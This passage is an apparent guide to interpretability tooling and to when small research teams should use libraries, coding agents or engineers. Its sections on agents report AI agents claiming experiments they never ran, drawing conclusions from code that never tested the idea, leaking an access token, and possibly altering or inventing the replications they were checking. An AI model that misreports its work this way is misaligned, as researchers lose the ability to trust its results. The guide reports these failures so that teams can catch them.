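One benefit of sharing a model is that results on the same SAEs are easier to compare. Biologists have likewise learned a lot by all studying the same few species of fly and mouse. Sharing becomes a problem when people mistake a peculiarity of the model for a general fact. For example, Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction that distorts SAE scores disrupted the ranking of latents in GPT-2 but not in the two Gemma 2 models, so someone who had worked only on Gemma would have missed the fault.

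To measure how much a release attracts researchers, someone could count papers on Gemma 2 before and after Gemma Scope and compare the change with that for similar models without SAEs. This would account for a general rise in interest in models of that size, but not for the effect of DeepMind's publicity.

### Small models and careful science

Some of the clustering would exist even if every tool worked equally well on every model. The theorist's sweep over GPT-2 Small pointed to a few layers where other people had already identified the individual heads. The same sweep over an 80-layer model takes far more runs and might point to a region with hundreds of heads that nobody has studied. Shai and colleagues looked for belief states in an even smaller transformer because they could calculate the correct belief for every possible input, and they would have gained nothing from a larger model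 at that stage.

This explanation works well for questions about how a mechanism operates, but less well as a defence of the whole pattern in the survey, since many questions about reasoning, deception or following instructions don't arise in a model that scores near chance on an exam. A theorist can check which kind of question they have by testing whether the small model shows the behaviour. If it doesn't, it doesn't help that the model is easy to study.

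### More researchers and more questions

The opposite view is that tools have widened the range of questions by letting in people who wouldn't otherwise have done interpretability research. The founders of Simplex, for example, were a neuroscientist and a physicist who brought a theory from outside machine learning and could test it with TransformerLens. The philosophy students at Northeastern University asked about gendered job titles and rhyme, topics an engineer working through standard benchmarks might never have explored.

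Users' opinions from the European pilot give some support. Heithoff and colleagues report that every participant who answered gave 5 out of 5 to the potential of no-code tools to bring in students, non-technical colleagues and people from other disciplines. Participants also worried that hiding the complexity would make results harder to reproduce and interpret. Only a handful of people seem to have answered, and all were already interpretability researchers, so the scores are insiders' predictions and not evidence of who would join the field.

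New tools can reduce the share of a field's papers that ask unusual questions while increasing the number of such papers. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, and 30 of them ask questions that no standard tool covers. New tools then bring in many more people, and the field publishes 400 papers a year, of which 60 ask such questions. The share has fallen from 30% to 15%, but the number has doubled. Someone who reads a random sample of papers will think the field has become more repetitive, even though it produces more unusual work than before.

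The tools did no harm in this example if the newcomers behind the extra 300 papers would otherwise have done no interpretability research, as is clearly true of the philosophy students. They did some harm if they drew people away from working with an engineer to study weights or training. That may be true of an experienced theorist who settles for an SAE project because SAEs are already available.

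Studying a wider range of subjects also doesn't necessarily lead to a wider range of methods. The philosophy students asked original questions, but all of them used the logit lens on the same Llama model, because that was what their notebook provided.

The review by Sawant and Krejčí suggests how the field looked to newcomers by mid-2026. They searched Google Scholar and a large preprint server, concentrating on work from 2025 and 2026. They accepted studies of image models and models that control robots as well as language models, so the range of subjects had grown well beyond GPT-2. The methods they list in their criteria are circuit analysis, SAEs, transcoders and steering vectors, all of which a researcher can use with free tools. They don't list learning coefficients or parameter decomposition, though both could fall under the general heading of mechanistic interpretability.

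For each paper, Sawant and Krejčí recorded the model's type and size, the method, and whether the code was public, which are almost exactly the facts needed to test the narrowing argument. However, they selected papers partly by method and by whether the results were "actionable", so their collection would lean towards methods with good tools even if the field didn't. They also did not judge the quality of individual studies, which is normal for this kind of review.

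The review recommends TransformerLens as a key practical tool for rapid testing. The only models it mentions alongside the library are the GPT-2 family, although TransformerLens supported thousands of models by then. A theorist who uses the review to choose a project will find a method, a library and a small model from 2019 that are all easy to start with, but will have to find out elsewhere whether they suit the research question.

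## Deciding between a tool, a coding agent and an engineer

A small team that chooses its research question before its tools may find that no library supports the experiment. It can then give the missing work to a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code with limited supervision), find an engineer or change the experiment. The best choice may differ among the six engineering jobs: exposing activations, running the model, training auxiliary models, storing data, verifying results and maintaining code.

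### A procedure for a small team

1. Describe the experiment in a few sentences. Name the model, the activations to read or change, the prompts, the score, and a result that would count against the hypothesis.
2. Go through the six jobs and cross out the ones this experiment doesn't need.
3. For each remaining job, look for a maintained tool that does it for this exact model. A recent release and a published test on the model are good signs.
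4. For each job that no tool covers, work out how the team would notice a wrong result. If it could do so without reading the code, an agent can do the job. If not, the team needs someone who can read the code.
5. If the team has no such person, find one before starting, or make the experiment smaller.

Describing the experiment precisely often reduces the engineering work. A project to "study deception in Kimi K2.5" could need all six jobs, while testing whether a linear probe on one layer separates honest from dishonest answers needs only the residual stream and a few hundred conversations.

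Under this procedure, the team gives agents only work that it can check, because recent studies found that agents are much better at getting code to run than at judging what the results mean.

### Completed experiments, rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was whether changing a language model's weights could control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The agents could use that model's internal activations.

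Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to AI models and a separate budget for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering the research required, although the organisers had to patch a bug in OpenClaw, the software that ran them. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPUs that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

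But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, abandoned them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". Automated reviewers had already raised many of the same objections, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

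Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's organisers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw similar failures. Stronger models have since come out, so the result may not hold for long.

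The findings are fairly encouraging for a conceptual researcher, who should be good at what the agents did badly, such as choosing suitable data and recognising when an approach has failed. But the researcher may not be able to tell whether the agent's code ran the intended experiment.

### Agents that explain circuits

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers with known circuits. The agents used tools based on TransformerLens to observe each component, propose what it did and test that explanation by intervening. Human judges rated the test plans for 17 of the 163 components.

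| Model | Code that ran without an error | Quality of test plans (0–2) | Tasks identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 1.71 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 1.24 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 1.41 | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 62% | 0.71 | 25% |

GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but often failed to run them, while Claude ran its code reliably but planned weaker tests. Common errors included arrays of the wrong shape, misuse of TransformerLens and positions shifted by the start marker. When one of these errors stops the program, the agent gets an error message and can try again.

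A skipped experiment is harder to notice. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without the fixed sequence of steps. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in the remaining four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. Even so, it identified the task as often as the agent that followed the steps (77% of the time). A researcher who looked only at the answers couldn't have told which ones were based on experiments.

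Agents also report experiments that they never ran. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have removed components and measured the effect, although their code showed otherwise. The talk presents MechEvalAgent, which checks interpretability research by running it again. According to *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), MechEvalAgent's developers had to restrict its access to files in case it changed the work it was checking, and they used a separate agent to verify its replications in case it invented them. A team can use one agent to check another, but a person should still compare the reported numbers with the saved output.

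Testing an agent on a famous result, such as the circuit that picks "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John, can be misleading because the underlying model may have memorised the answer or be able to guess it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested their agent on six published circuit analyses, including that one, and it seemed competitive with human experts. But the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component, yet did about as well as a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once.

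The published answers weren't always right either. One paper described an attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. A team can test an agent better on a small model with a planted behaviour, because the team knows the answer and the agent can't have read it.

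### Agents that search for latents

In another test, *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), agents had to find the latent that best represents each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or a tax form. They searched Gemma Scope dictionaries of 131,072 latents each. An agent could write texts and see which latents they activated. For each concept, it then submitted one latent, which the benchmark compared with an expert's choice.

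| Measure | Best agent score | Expert's latent |
|---|---|---|
| Separating texts with the concept from other texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the model towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

For steering, a language model rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each output expressed the concept. The score is

100 × (rating with steering − control rating) / 4,

where the control is the better of no steering and steering in a random direction. The best agent's latents therefore raised the rating by about 1.3 points, and the expert's by 2.3.

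The benchmark scored agents partly on steering, which they couldn't test during their search. Some of the expert latents also came from Neuronpedia's public steering presets, which people had presumably chosen because they steer well. The gap might shrink if agents could try steering. But Tan and colleagues found that agents often misread the measurements they did have, which more access wouldn't necessarily fix.

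Giving agents more interpretability tools hasn't always helped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports no clear gains from activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

### Why the check matters more than the agent

A short calculation shows how much depends on checking. Suppose an agent's code is right with probability p, correct code always passes the team's check, and wrong code passes with probability m. The share of accepted results that are wrong is

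(1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m).

| Agent's code is right | Check misses | Accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | Half of errors | 11% |
| 90% of the time | Half of errors | 5% |
| 80% of the time | One error in 20 | 1% |

In an example with invented numbers, switching to an agent that makes half as many mistakes helps less than improving the check to catch 19 out of 20 errors. A conceptual researcher can often design such a check without being a good programmer, by finding inputs for which the theory or the model's structure determines the correct answer in advance.

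### Libraries that expect agents

Maintainers of interpretability tools are also starting to use agents. Larson was developing a tool for TransformerLens that would have Claude draft an adapter for a model architecture, given only the architecture's Hugging Face identifier. A contributor would then finish the adapter and run the project's tests.

This is a sensible job for an agent because it can check its work against the original Hugging Face model. But the tests can miss a hook with the wrong label. If an adapter for GPT-2 swapped the names of the queries and keys without changing the calculation, the model's predictions would stay the same. To catch this, a contributor could calculate the attention pattern from the labelled queries and keys and compare it with the model's own.

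Neuronpedia wrote interp-engine with AI assistance that Lin describes as "carefully directed and validated". It checked the engine's outputs against those of Hugging Face Transformers and other interpretability engines. Neuronpedia released interp-engine for agents as well as people. mlxterp's *Agentic Interpretability Guide* describes loops in which an agent runs experiments overnight with another interpretability library.

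Maintained open-source libraries make coding agents more useful to a team without an engineer, because the team has less new code to check when the agent calls tested functions. For example, agents have had more success adding hooks to vLLM-Lens than reasoning about the inference engine underneath it. A team should therefore ask its agent to use or extend a maintained library before letting it write a replacement.

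### Three experiments

The table shows the procedure applied to a patching experiment on a small model, a set of probes on a very large one, and a new method for decomposing a model into parts.

| Job | Patching in Gemma 2 2B | Probes on Kimi K2.5 | New decomposition method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing activations | TransformerLens | vLLM-Lens | An existing library, if the method needs activations |
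| Running the model | One GPU | Someone who has run jobs on several machines | One GPU for toy models |
| Training auxiliary models | Not needed | A standard classifier | An agent, with someone who can read the code |
| Storing data | Not needed | An ordinary disk | An engineer, once the data outgrows one machine |
| Verifying results | The researcher | The researcher | The researcher on toy models, then an engineer as well |
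| Maintaining code | Fixed library versions | Fixed library versions | An engineer, if others will use the method |

Suppose the theorist repeats the patching sweep for the sentence about Mary and John in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. If the prompts again have 15 tokens and differ only at position 10, the sweep takes 390 runs. The theorist can predict 265 of the results by the same reasoning as for GPT-2 Small.

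An agent can write this code because an error would probably make some of those 265 values wrong. The theorist should calculate the expected values independently and compare them with the saved output, since the agent might report a check it never ran. Hiring an engineer for this would waste money.

**Probes on a trillion-parameter model.** Reading the residual stream is the easy part of this experiment, because vLLM-Lens already does it. The activations also need little storage. Goodfire's activations from a related Kimi model took up about 11 kilobytes per token after compression. At that rate, 371 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would need about 4 gigabytes. A laptop can train a standard classifier on that much data.

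The difficulty is getting four machines with 16 GPUs to run the model together. An agent may manage it, since the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues repaired their rented machines well. But those agents handled their budgets badly. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 for model calls in just over two days of a six-day project. At $3 per GPU an hour, 16 GPUs left running by accident cost $48 an hour, or nearly $2,900 over a 60-hour weekend. The team should set a spending limit and an automatic shutdown that the agent can't change.

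It should also limit the agent's credentials. One agent in the study saved an access token in its code repository, where anyone who could read the repository might have found it.

A few days of help from someone who runs a university's computing cluster may be enough for this project. The team needs a longer commitment if it wants to study attention heads next and interp-engine doesn't support the model, because someone then has to add hooks inside the inference engine, where mistakes are easy to miss.

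No existing tool supports a decomposition method that the team has just invented. An agent can write the code, but someone has to be able to tell whether an unexpected result comes from a wrong theory, bad settings or a bug.

David Chanin, who audited the SAE benchmarks, tried handing much of this work to Claude Opus 4.6. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, he describes asking it to improve a training method on an artificial model with about 16,000 known features. Each training run took about 20 minutes on one GPU. The main measure was the F1 score, which is high when latents activate on all the right inputs and few wrong ones. It rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin. One of Claude's ideas came from a 2010 paper Chanin had never heard of.

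In one run, a bug kept Claude's code from testing the new idea at all, and Claude confidently concluded that the idea had failed. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. A theorist without his experience might have dropped a good idea.

The results also may not hold outside the artificial model. Chanin suspects that Claude tuned the method too closely to that one test, and early trials on real language models were mixed. He estimates that properly evaluating a single change on those models can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing.

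The team should therefore begin with toy models whose correct decomposition it knows, and let the agent try many ideas on them. *MetaSAEs* (2026), which introduces a new way to train SAEs, used Claude Code to write code from detailed specifications, and the author then reviewed all of it. A theorist who can write such specifications and review the code may not need an engineer until the method moves to a real language model. Otherwise, the theorist should bring in an engineer as a full collaborator from the start, because the method will probably change as the experiments fail.

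### When to hire

Coding agents haven't removed the demand for engineers at laboratories that use them heavily. Anthropic develops Claude but has recently advertised for interpretability engineers. Goodfire's *you and your research agent* reports that every researcher and engineer at the company uses AI tools daily. Goodfire still had two people managing the code for its parameter decomposition method. Both companies work on larger systems than most small teams do, so their hiring is a poor guide for someone patching Gemma 2 2B.

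An agent is cheaper than an engineer. Anthropic's advertisement for a research engineer lists a minimum salary of $315,000 a year, or about $6,000 a week, while each Claude agent in the NeurIPS study used less than $1,500 of model calls in six days. But the $1,500 excludes GPUs and the time a researcher needs to check the work, which may be the larger cost for someone who reads code slowly.

A team has probably outgrown its tools when several of these things keep happening:

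- Researchers repair the same private changes to a library after every update.
- Nobody on the team has read most of the code behind its main result.
- Two people run the same experiment, get different numbers and can't find out why.
- Jobs fail overnight and wait until someone has time to restart them.
- The team drops good questions because its library can't support them.

Before hiring, the team could record for a month how much time it loses to such problems. If four researchers each lose a day a week, that is nearly enough work to occupy a full-time engineer. If they each lose an hour a week, a better check or a different library is probably enough.

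If the missing feature would be useful to other people, a cheaper option is to pay a maintainer to add it to a public library. Bryce Meyer asked for $10,000 to work on TransformerLens for two months, so a team with a modest grant could afford this. The maintainer would also be available to repair the feature after the next update if the funding continued.
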